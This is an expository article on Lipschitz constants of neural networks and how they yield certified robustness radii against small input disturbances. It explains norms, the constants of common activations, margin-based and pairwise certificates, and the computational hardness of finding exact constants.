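# Lipschitz Constants as Certificates of Stability for Learned Models

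## What is a Lipschitz constant, and which one is the smallest?

A Lipschitz constant of a function is an upper limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. If a function has Lipschitz constant 5, then moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most five times that distance, wherever the input started and whichever way it moved. The idea comes from nineteenth-century analysis. It matters in machine learning because a trained model is a function that turns inputs such as images or sensor readings into scores or control signals, and many trained models react strongly to tiny changes in their input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), a tutorial on the subject, describes disturbances too small to see on a display or hear through a loudspeaker that still change a network's answer. A Lipschitz constant limits how much any disturbance can change the output,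 including disturbances that nobody tested.

The German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903) first wrote down a version of the condition in an 1864 study of Fourier series. The condition is best known for guaranteeing that a differential equation $y' = f(x, y)$ has a unique solution, and MacTutor's *Rudolf Otto Sigismund Lipschitz* gives this use as the reason people remember his name.

### The definition

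All the definition needs is a way to measure distance on each side. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its members. The distance is zero only between a point and itself, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a detour through a third point. Let $f$ send points of a metric space $X$, with distance $d_X$, to points of a metric space $Y$, with distance $d_Y$. A number $L \ge 0$ is a Lipschitz constant of $f$ if

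$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le L \, d_X(x, x') \quad \text{for all } x, x' \in X.$$

A function with such a number is called Lipschitz, or $L$-Lipschitz.

Most learned models take and return vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The distance between two vectors is then the size of their difference, and a norm is a rule for measuring that size. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the absolute values of the coordinates, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm takes the largest of them. An $\ell_\infty$ disturbance of size 0.01 may therefore alter every pixel of an image by 0.01, while an $\ell_2$ disturbance of size 0.01 has to share that length among all the pixels. The input and the output can have different norms, as in the definition that Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*,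 work with:

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_q \le L \, \|x - x'\|_p .$$

A Lipschitz constant quoted without its norms is close to meaningless, because the choice of norms can change its value a great deal. For example, if a function adds up the brightness of all 784 pixels of a small image, raising every pixel by 0.01 raises the sum by 7.84. That change to the input has size 0.01 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 0.28 in the $\ell_2$ norm, so the ratio of output change to input change is 784 for $\ell_\infty$ and 28 for $\ell_2$. No other change to the input gives a larger ratio in either norm, so these are the function's smallest Lipschitz constants.

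### The smallest constant

If 5 is a Lipschitz constant of $f$, so are 6 and 5,000. Usage varies on this point: Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, give the name to any number that satisfies the inequality, while Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, reserve it for the least one. "Smallest constant" avoids the confusion. It is the supremum of the ratio of output distance to input distance, meaning the least number that no ratio exceeds:

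$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_q}{\|x - x'\|_p} .$$

For $f(x) = x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 3, the ratio $|x^2 - y^2|/|x - y|$ equals $x + y$. For two different points in the interval, this sum can get arbitrarily close to 6 but never reaches it, so the smallest Lipschitz constant is 6. On the whole real line, $|x + y|$ grows without limit, so $x^2$ has no Lipschitz constant. The square root $\sqrt{x}$ has none on any interval that starts at 0, because its slope becomes infinite there. Between 0 and a small number $h$, its ratio is $\sqrt{h}/h = 1/\sqrt{h}$, which is 100 at $h = 0.0001$ and grows without limit as $h$ shrinks. The absolute value $|x|$ has a sharp corner at 0, but its smallest constant is 1 because its slope is only ever $-1$ or $1$ on either side.

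The smallest Lipschitz constant can usually be found from the function's slopes, which is easier than comparing all pairs of points. In one dimension, the ratio is the steepness of the line joining two points of the graph, and by the mean value theorem the function has the same slope somewhere between them. So the ratio never exceeds the steepest slope, but it gets arbitrarily close for pairs near the steepest point. The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which peaks at 6 on the interval from 0 to 3, so the smallest constant there is 6, as before.

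With several inputs and outputs, the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of all partial derivatives at $x$, takes the place of the slope. Walking in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adding up the changes on the way gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \int_0^1 J\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,(x - x')\, dt .$$

Each matrix under the integral can stretch the vector $x - x'$ by at most its operator norm, $\|J\|_{p \to q} = \max_{v \ne 0} \|Jv\|_q / \|v\|_p$. The whole change is therefore at most the largest such norm times $\|x - x'\|_p$. A short step in the most stretched direction at the worst point shows that no smaller number would do, and so

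$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_x \|J(x)\|_{p \to q} .$$

The argument works only if the domain is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the domain stays inside it. Otherwise, the formula can give a value that is far too small. Suppose $f$ is 0 on $[0, 1]$, 1 on $[1.1, 2]$, and undefined in between. Its slope is zero everywhere on its domain, so the formula gives 0, but its smallest Lipschitz constant is 10 because the output changes by 1 across a gap of 0.1.

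When $f$ has a single output, $J$ has one row, the gradient, and Jordan and Dimakis call its operator norm the dual norm of the gradient. For $\ell_2$ inputs, the dual norm is also the $\ell_2$ norm. For $\ell_\infty$ inputs, it is the $\ell_1$ norm, because every coordinate can move by the full amount at once and the absolute values of the partial derivatives add up. The gradient of the pixel sum is 784 ones, so its dual norm is 784 for $\ell_\infty$ inputs and $\sqrt{784} = 28$ for $\ell_2$ inputs.

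Many neural networks have kinks, where no gradient exists. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of volume zero, and the supremum of the derivative's norm over the remaining points still gives the smallest constant. The function must be Lipschitz for this to hold, because a step function has slope zero everywhere except at its jump but has no Lipschitz constant. When a continuous function is made of finitely many linear pieces, its output along a straight path can change no faster on each piece than that piece's matrix allows. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) therefore computes the smallest constant of such a network as the largest operator norm among its pieces.

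Software can compute the wrong gradient at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x - \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, which equals $x$ for every $x$. PyTorch sets the slope of $\max(0, x)$ at $x = 0$ to 0, so its automatic differentiation returns a slope of 2 there, although the function's slope is 1 everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the networks where this error can occur occupy zero volume in the space of possible parameters.

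### Matrices and the spectral norm

The map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ has Jacobian $W$ at every point, and $b$ cancels when one output is subtracted from another. Its smallest Lipschitz constant is therefore the operator norm of $W$. When inputs and outputs are both measured in the $\ell_2$ norm, this is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector's length.

Take the matrix that the textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* uses as its example:

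$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends a vector $(a, b)$ of length 1 to $(3a,\; 4a + 5b)$, whose squared length is

$$9a^2 + (4a + 5b)^2 = 25(a^2 + b^2) + 40ab = 25 + 40ab .$$

Since $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, the product $ab$ is at most $1/2$, with equality when $a = b = 1/\sqrt{2}$. The largest squared length is therefore 45, and the spectral norm is $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. The textbook gets the same number with a method that works for any matrix. It forms $A^\top A$, finds its eigenvalues (here 45 and 5) and takes the square root of the largest. The eigenvalues of $A$ itself are 3 and 5, so a matrix's largest eigenvalue can be smaller than its spectral norm.

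The operator norm is easier to compute for the other two norms because it takes only one pass over the matrix entries. For $\ell_1$ on both sides, it is the largest column sum of absolute values, as Gouk and colleagues note, and for $\ell_\infty$ it is the largest row sum of absolute values. For $A$, these are 7 and 9. To find the spectral norm of a large matrix, programs usually multiply a vector by $W$ and then by its transpose, repeatedly, until the vector's direction converges to the one $W$ stretches most.

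### What a neural network is made of

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and then passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation. The commonest activation is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. With $K$ layers, and no activation after the last, the network is

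$$f(x) = W_K\,\rho\big(W_{K-1} \cdots \rho(W_1 x + b_1) \cdots + b_{K-1}\big) + b_K .$$

The last layer of a classifier returns one score for each class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The predicted label jumps at the boundary between classes, so it cannot be a Lipschitz function of the input. Brau and colleagues point out that when people call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that its scores are Lipschitz.

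The smallest Lipschitz constant of a weight matrix is its operator norm, which leaves the activations. Most activations apply one scalar function to each coordinate separately, so the activation layer's smallest constant in any $\ell_p$ norm is the steepest slope of that function. The sigmoid $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ has slope $\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$, a product of two positive numbers that add up to 1. Such a product is at most $1/4$, and the slope reaches this value at $x = 0$.

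Softmax turns a whole vector of scores into probabilities $s_1, \dots, s_n$ by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, so one has to look at its full Jacobian. The diagonal entries are $s_i(1 - s_i)$ and the others are $-s_i s_j$. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to

$$s_i(1 - s_i) + s_i \sum_{j \ne i} s_j = 2 s_i (1 - s_i) \le \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which settles the $\ell_\infty$ case. The matrix is symmetric, so the column sums and the $\ell_1$ case are the same. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, carries the bound over to every norm in between with an interpolation inequality, and shows that no number below $1/2$ works in any of them.

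Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey, collect the smallest constants of the usual activations:

| Activation | Formula | Smallest constant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, x)$ | 1 |
| Tanh | $\tanh(x)$ | 1 |
| Softplus | $\log(1 + e^x)$ | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1 + e^{-x})$ | 1/4 |
| Softmax | $e^{x_i} / \sum_j e^{x_j}$ | 1/2 |
| Swish | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | about 1.10 |
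| GELU | $x\,\Phi(x)$, with $\Phi$ the normal distribution function | about 1.13 |

The literature often gives 1 as the Lipschitz constant of sigmoid and softmax. Luo and colleagues trace the sigmoid figure to Scaman and Virmaux and the softmax figure to Gouk and colleagues, and Nair lists nine papers that assume 1 for softmax. The number 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant for both functions, but not the smallest. Using 1 instead of 1/4 for each of ten sigmoid layers makes the product of their constants about a million times larger.

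### Combining functions

A network is a composition, so the most useful rule concerns what happens when one function feeds another. If $f$ has constant $L_f$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then $g \circ f$, which applies $f$ first, has constant $L_g L_f$. The proof applies the definition twice:

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(x'))\| \le L_g \|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L_g L_f \|x - x'\| .$$

The product of the Lipschitz constants of $f$ and $g$ is a Lipschitz constant of $g \circ f$, provided that the norm on the output of $f$ is also the norm on the input of $g$. Applying this layer by layer shows that the product of the layers' constants is a Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

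The product of two functions' smallest Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz constant for their composition, but it may not be the smallest one. Let $f$ double the first coordinate of a vector in $\mathbb{R}^2$ and halve the second, and let $g$ do the opposite. Each has smallest constant 2, so the product is 4, but the composition is the identity, whose smallest constant is 1. The product is too large because $f$ and $g$ stretch vectors most in different directions, and multiplying the constants ignores direction.

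Adding two functions adds their constants, by the triangle inequality. A residual block, which adds a layer's input back to its output, computes $x + \varphi(x)$ and so has constant $1 + L_\varphi$. In the $\ell_2$ norm, stacking the outputs of two functions into one longer vector gives the constant $\sqrt{L_f^2 + L_g^2}$, so two scores with constants 3 and 4 form a pair with constant 5. Luo and colleagues prove the same rule for a general $\ell_p$ norm with finite $p$, using $p$-th powers and a $p$-th root. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the larger of the two constants is enough.

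### Global and local constants

A Lipschitz constant is global if it holds over the whole input space. A local constant covers only pairs of points that both lie in a stated region, most often a ball around one input. The function $x^2$ has no global constant, but on the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 its smallest constant is 2.2. The smallest local constant never exceeds the smallest global one and may be far below it. The sigmoid's smallest global constant is 0.25, but between 4 and 6, where the curve is nearly flat, its smallest local constant is about 0.018.

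The word "local" also has two other uses. Nair defines the local constant at a single point, as the limit of the ratio as the second point approaches the first. For a differentiable function, this is the norm of the Jacobian at that point. Splittgerber warns against confusing the local constant with the mathematical term "locally Lipschitz", which describes a function that has some Lipschitz constant near each point, possibly a different one each time. For example, $x^2$ is locally Lipschitz on the whole line.

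### Too large is safe, too small is not

The smallest constant of a deep network is hard to compute, so in practice people use estimates. Whether an estimate is too high or too low matters more than how far off it is. For example, if the input to the matrix $A$, whose smallest constant is 6.71, is disturbed by a vector of length 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.67. Using 10 as the constant gives a bound of 1.0, which is cautious but correct. Someone who mistakes the largest eigenvalue, 5, for the largest stretch gets a bound of 0.5, which is wrong because a disturbance along the direction $(1, 1)$ moves the output by 0.67.

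Scaman and Virmaux value upper bounds above other estimates for this reason. A Lipschitz bound is a computed number with a proof that it is at least as large as the smallest constant. There are other ways to prove that a classifier's prediction will survive a disturbance, but a proof that uses the Lipschitz constant has to start from such a bound. Evaluating the Jacobian at many sampled inputs and keeping the largest norm gives only a lower bound, since the function may be steeper between the samples. Splittgerber's algorithm uses sampled Jacobians as a lower bound and gradually lowers a separately proved upper bound to meet it.

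The same mistake can come from the activations. Nair cites a 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues that puts the softmax constant at $1/4$, half its true value, so a guarantee that relies on that figure is unproven. The mistake is easier to overlook with GELU. For ReLU networks, it is correct to multiply the spectral norms of the weight matrices and count every activation as 1. Twelve GELU activations add a further factor of about 4.3 under the composition rule, and without it the product may be smaller than the network's true constant.

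## How does a Lipschitz constant guarantee that a prediction will not change?

A classifier changes its prediction only when another class's score overtakes the winning score. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the scores can move when the input changes by a given amount, so the input must change by at least a certain amount to erase the winner's lead. This amount is the certified radius, and computing it from the scores and a Lipschitz bound takes one subtraction and one division.

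### Two classes

A classifier with two classes needs only one score $f(x)$, with positive values standing for one class and negative values for the other. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz bound for $f$, and let $\delta$ be a disturbance added to the input. Then

$$|f(x + \delta) - f(x)| \le L \, \|\delta\| .$$

To change sign, the score has to travel at least as far as zero, a distance of $|f(x)|$. Any disturbance that changes the prediction must therefore satisfy $L\|\delta\| \ge |f(x)|$, and every disturbance shorter than

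$$r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{L}$$

leaves the prediction as it was. A score of 2 with $L = 4$ gives a radius of 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the score could reach zero, which is a tie, so the guarantee covers strictly smaller disturbances.

### Many classes and the $\sqrt{2}$

With more classes, let $F(x)$ be the vector of scores and $y$ the predicted class. The margin is the lead of $y$ over the runner-up:

$$M(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x) .$$

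Let $L$ be a Lipschitz bound for the whole score vector, with the $\ell_2$ norm on both sides. Suppose that a disturbance $\delta$ lets some class $j$ draw level with $y$. Call the fall in the winner's score $a$ and the rise in the rival's score $b$. Together they must close the gap, so $a + b \ge M$. The score vector has moved by at least $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, because these two coordinates alone account for that much. Since $2(a^2 + b^2) - (a + b)^2 = (a - b)^2 \ge 0$,

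$$M \le a + b \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le \sqrt{2}\, L \,\|\delta\| .$$

The certified radius is therefore

$$r(x) = \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\, L} .$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the winning score by $M/2$ and raises the rival score by $M/2$. This moves the score vector by only $M/\sqrt{2}$, rather than $M$. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) introduced the certificate in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

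For example, if a network with $L = 3$ returns the scores 4.0, 1.9 and 0.5, the margin is 2.1 and the radius is $2.1 / (\sqrt{2} \times 3) \approx 0.495$.

The factor depends on the norm. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, prove that if the $\ell_p$ norm measures both inputs and scores, the factor is $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The proof is the same: for a fixed sum $a + b$, the length $(a^p + b^p)^{1/p}$ is smallest when $a = b$. The factor is 1 for $\ell_1$, $\sqrt{2}$ for $\ell_2$ and 2 for $\ell_\infty$. Under $\ell_\infty$, both scores can move by the full $L\|\delta\|$ at once.

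The factor is also 2 when $L$ bounds each score separately rather than the whole vector. Li and colleagues had to use this factor for an earlier design that computes each class's score with its own 1-Lipschitz network, since one disturbance can then lower the winning score and raise the rival's, each at the maximum rate the bound allows. If the 3 in the example bounded only each score separately, the radius would be $2.1/6 = 0.35$.

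Many classifiers end with a softmax, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues take the margin before the softmax. Taking it after the softmax is also valid but gives a smaller radius. In the example, the two highest probabilities are about 0.868 and 0.106, a margin of about 0.761. Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, which halves the bound to 1.5, so the radius is 0.359.

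### A separate constant for each pair of classes

The difference $F_y - F_j$ is a function with a single output, so the two-class argument applies to it directly. If $K_{yj}$ is a Lipschitz bound for this difference, class $j$ cannot catch up within a distance of $(F_y - F_j)/K_{yj}$. The certified radius is the smallest of these distances:

$$r(x) = \min_{j \ne y} \frac{F_y(x) - F_j(x)}{K_{yj}} .$$

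Because $a + b \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, the smallest Lipschitz constant of the difference between any two scores is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that of the score vector. When both forms use the smallest constants, the pairwise radius is therefore at least as large as the radius from the margin form, and it can be much larger.

In another example, a linear classifier with two input features has a weight matrix with rows $(2, \sqrt{3})$, $(0, \sqrt{3})$ and $(-2, \sqrt{3})$, and its scores at some input are again 4.0, 1.9 and 0.5. The spectral norm of the matrix is 3, so the margin form gives a radius of 0.495 as before. The first two rows differ by $(2, 0)$, which has length 2, so the boundary with the second class is $2.1/2 = 1.05$ away. The first and third rows differ by $(4, 0)$, so the boundary with the third class is $3.5/4 = 0.875$ away. The pairwise radius is therefore 0.875, set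 by the class with the lowest score. The margin form gives a smaller radius because its constant of 3 comes from the second feature, which shifts all three scores equally and so cannot change their order.

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) starts with a looser bound that gives each class its own Lipschitz constant and adds the constants of the two classes being compared, $K_y + K_j$. In the linear example, this certifies a radius of only 0.48. The paper's tighter variant directly bounds the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two class scores.

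Ten classes form 45 pairs, and 1,000 classes form 499,500. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) lists the computation needed for pairwise bounds during training as a limitation for very deep networks and for large numbers of classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe a compromise that needs less computation. If the last layer is linear with weight rows $w_i$, and $L_{\text{sub}}$ is a Lipschitz bound for all the layers before it, then $L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_y - w_j\|_2$ is a valid $K_{yj}$. The earlier layers, which take the most computation to bound, then need only one bound for all pairs.

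The pairwise idea is older than the margin form. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) used it with local constants, bounding the gradient of $F_y - F_j$ only within a ball of radius $R$ around the input. The guarantee therefore cannot extend beyond $R$. The certified radius is the smaller of $R$ and the score gap divided by the local constant, and one can choose $R$ to maximize it.

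Suppose a two-class score is $4 - x^2$ and the input is $x = 1$, where the score is 3. The score has no global Lipschitz constant, but within a distance $R$ of the input its slope is at most $2(1 + R)$ in size. The prediction cannot change within the smaller of $R$ and the quotient $3/(2(1 + R))$. This guaranteed distance is 0.5 for $R = 0.5$, where the quotient is 1, and 0.75 for $R = 1$, where the quotient is 0.75. It is largest, at about 0.82, when $R$ equals the quotient. The true distance to the boundary at $x = 2$ is 1. In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, local Lipschitz bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones.

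### Margin and constant count only together

Multiplying all the scores in the first example by ten gives 40, 19 and 5, which raises the margin to 21 and the Lipschitz bound to 30. The radius is still $21/(\sqrt{2} \times 30) \approx 0.495$. The rescaled network makes the same predictions on every input, so it is exactly as robust as the original.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness. A Lipschitz constant of 1 is therefore evidence of robustness only if the margins are large relative to it.

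Brau and colleagues give an example of a large margin that provides little stability. On one small photograph, an ordinary image classifier called ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but changing the photograph by a distance of about 0.07 can reduce the margin to zero, an average drop of about 146 per unit of distance. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph, over three times that distance. Training methods for certified networks therefore enlarge the margin while holding the Lipschitz constant fixed.

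### What a radius means in another norm

A certificate applies to the norm used to compute it, and converting it to another norm can greatly weaken the guarantee. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has $32 \times 32$ pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A common test radius is $36/255$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, with each number on a scale from 0 to 1. Image files usually store 256 brightness levels, so $1/255$ is one level.

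If a disturbance changes all 3,072 numbers by $t$, its $\ell_2$ length is $t\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4\,t$. To stay within $36/255$, $t$ can be at most about $0.65/255$. The certificate therefore covers a change of just under 36 brightness levels in a single number, or of one level in any 1,295 numbers, but not a change of one level in all 3,072.

Conversely, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $t$ covers every $\ell_2$ disturbance of length up to $t$, because no coordinate can exceed the length of the vector. Tsuzuku and colleagues report a median $\ell_2$ radius of 1.02 on images of $28 \times 28$ pixels, which converts to 0.036 in $\ell_\infty$. They compare this with a method by Kolter and Wong that certified an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1 for over 94% of examples on the same network design. Which method is stronger depends on the norm, since Kolter and Wong's radius is almost three times larger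 in $\ell_\infty$ but converts to only 0.1 in $\ell_2$, about a tenth of 1.02.

Computing the Lipschitz constant in the norm of interest avoids converting the radius from another norm. For a linear two-class score $f$ with weights $w$ and $d$ inputs, the direct $\ell_\infty$ radius is $|f(x)|/\|w\|_1$, while converting the $\ell_2$ radius gives $|f(x)|/(\sqrt{d}\,\|w\|_2)$. The two radii are equal when all weights have the same absolute value, as in the sum of 784 pixels. If the score depends on only one of the 784 pixels, the direct radius is 28 times larger.

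Some harmless changes are large in every one of these norms. Shifting a finely patterned image sideways by one pixel hardly alters what a person sees, but it can change most of the pixel values by a lot, so an $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ certificate of the usual size does not cover it.

### Stable is not the same as correct

The guarantee does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that if a model is confidently wrong at an input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the surrounding ball. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though the certified radius may be tiny. A network may resist every disturbance of a given size even if nobody can prove it, so a small certified radius is not evidence that a small disturbance would change the prediction.

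No useful classifier can have a large radius everywhere, because some inputs always lie close to the boundary between two classes. Leino and colleagues deal with this by adding an extra class that means "cannot certify". At a chosen radius $\varepsilon$, its score is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the winner:

$$F_\bot(x) = \max_{j \ne y} \big( F_j(x) + K_{yj}\,\varepsilon \big) .$$

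For the linear classifier above, this score is 3.7 at $\varepsilon = 0.8$, below the winning 4.0, so the model answers. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$ the score is 4.1, so the model abstains. If two inputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other and the model answers on both at radius $\varepsilon/2$, the answers must agree, because the midpoint lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both inputs and so has the same predicted class as each of them.

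To score a whole model, researchers combine stability with correctness. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius exceeds $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{CRA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, \text{the prediction at } x_i \text{ is } y_i \ \text{ and } \ r(x_i) > \varepsilon \,\big] .$$

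Here $y_i$ is the true label, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise. If a model gets eight of ten test images right and five of those eight have a radius above $\varepsilon$, its CRA is 50%, whatever the radii of the two misclassified images. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, build the same rule into the margin, which they measure from the true class and set to zero when the prediction is wrong. This margin can be computed on a test set but not when the model is in use, because nobody knows the true label then and the radius can only apply to the model's own prediction.

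CRA is a lower bound on the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every disturbance up to $\varepsilon$. Attacks give an upper bound, because each successful attack proves that the model fails on that input. One CIFAR-10 network by Li and colleagues had a CRA of 58.3% at $\varepsilon = 36/255$ and an accuracy of 64.1% under the stronger of two attacks, so the true share for that test lies between these figures.

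### When the radius is the true distance

The certified radius is at most the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and there are several places where it can fall short. Tsuzuku and colleagues write them as a chain:

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\text{computed bound}} \le \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{smallest global constant}} \le \frac{\text{margin}}{\text{smallest local constant}} \le \text{true distance} .$$

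The margin form is exact if the gap between the scores closes at the maximum possible rate all the way to the boundary. This is always true for a two-class linear score. Hein and Andriushchenko show that their pairwise bound is exact for linear classifiers with any number of classes, so the 0.875 in the example is the true distance.

The signed distance function $f$ is a nonlinear two-class score with the same property. Its absolute value is the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of the other class, and its sign shows which side of the boundary $x$ is on. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. If $x$ and $x'$ are on the same side, a route from $x$ to the other class can go through $x'$, so the two distances differ by at most $\|x - x'\|$. If they are on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to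 the boundary add up to at most $\|x - x'\|$. With $L = 1$, the certified radius is $|f(x)|$, which by definition is the true distance.

Béthune and colleagues note that when $f$ is a signed distance function, an attacker can find the smallest successful disturbance in one step. The gradient has length 1 almost everywhere and points directly away from the nearest boundary point where $f$ is positive, or directly towards it where $f$ is negative, so the step $-f(x)\nabla f(x)$ lands exactly on the boundary. The certificate is still correct, because it covers only disturbances smaller than the distance to the boundary.

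*The Signed Distance Function* proposed in 2005 that classifiers should learn the signed distance from data instead of learning the class labels directly. But the distance to the ideal boundary is known only if the boundary itself is known. When it is, a 1-Lipschitz network can fit even a jagged boundary. Béthune and colleagues trained such a network on the signed distance to the fourth stage of the Koch snowflake, a curve that is almost a fractal. On real data, one can instead train the classifier's score to have a gradient of length 1. Brau and colleagues state that a smooth score whose gradient has length 1 throughout a region containing the boundary equals the signed distance near the boundary.

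### Regression and image segmentation

A model that predicts quantities needs no margin, because by definition its output stays within $L\varepsilon$ of the original value. However, rescaling the outputs to lower the constant would change the predictions, because the outputs have units. If two training inputs lie 0.1 apart and their correct outputs differ by 5, any function that fits both has a constant of at least 50. Béthune and colleagues therefore accept that limiting the constant restricts what a regression model can fit, although it does not restrict a classifier's decision boundaries.

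Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, for example road, car or pedestrian. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certify it by treating the scores of all pixels as one long vector, which can move by at most $L\varepsilon$. Each pixel has its own margin and so its own radius $r_i$. An attacker who wants to change several pixels has to share the movement among them. In the $\ell_2$ norm, changing a set of pixels together is possible only if

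$$\sum_{i \in \text{set}} r_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2 .$$

To find the largest number of pixels that could change at once, one sorts the radii and counts how many of their squares can be added, smallest first, before the sum exceeds $\varepsilon^2$. Suppose five pixels have radii 0.03, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.20, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Four of the radii are below 0.1, so any one of those four pixels might change. The first three squares add up to 0.0061, and adding the fourth brings the sum to 0.0125, which exceeds $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, so at most three pixels can change at once.

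When the guarantee is about accuracy, pixels that the model already misclassifies get a radius of zero. Massena and colleagues also define a stability measure that compares the disturbed prediction with the original one. It needs no true labels, so it works on new images. Their bound is conservative because it allows for every change in the score vector up to length $L\varepsilon$, including many that no disturbance of the image could cause.

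On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, their network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.8% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image, reached 83.1% with a different network but took about a minute per image. At $\varepsilon = 0.17$ the gap in accuracy was wider, with 77.3% for their network and 84.8% for randomized smoothing.

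These radii are small for images of this size. A $1024 \times 1024$ Cityscapes image contains about 3.1 million numbers, and an $\ell_2$ disturbance of length 0.1 can change only about 650 of them by one brightness level each. For a network that finds polyps in endoscopy images, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that it would miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels at the same $\varepsilon$.

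## How is a trained network's Lipschitz constant bounded, and at what cost?

The certified radius has a Lipschitz bound in its denominator, so a bound ten times too large makes the radius ten times too small. No known method finds the smallest constant quickly for every network. The fastest method multiplies the norms of the layers. The slowest methods search through the network's linear pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

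A global bound has to be computed only once per network, so a slow method is more acceptable than it might seem. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that checking one input against a known bound takes milliseconds.

### Exact computation is NP-hard

The network $f(x) = \sum_k \max(0, w_k^\top x)$ has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and adds up their outputs. At any input, each neuron is either on or off, and the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors $w_k$ of the neurons that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off occurs at some input, so the smallest $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is the greatest length that the sum of a subset of the weight vectors can have. The number of subsets grows from about a million for 20 neurons to more than $10^{30}$ for 100.

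Scaman and Virmaux use networks of this form to prove that the problem is NP-hard. They show that anyone who could compute Lipschitz constants could also maximize a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, a problem already known to be NP-hard. Their theorem states that it is NP-hard to decide whether the smallest constant, in the $\ell_2$ norm, of a ReLU network with two weight matrices is at most a given number. An algorithm that always decided this in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size) would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

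Approximating the smallest Lipschitz constant is hard too. Jordan and Dimakis showed this in 2020 for ReLU networks with one output and the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant within a factor of $d^{1-c}$ on every network with $d$ inputs, for any $c > 0$.

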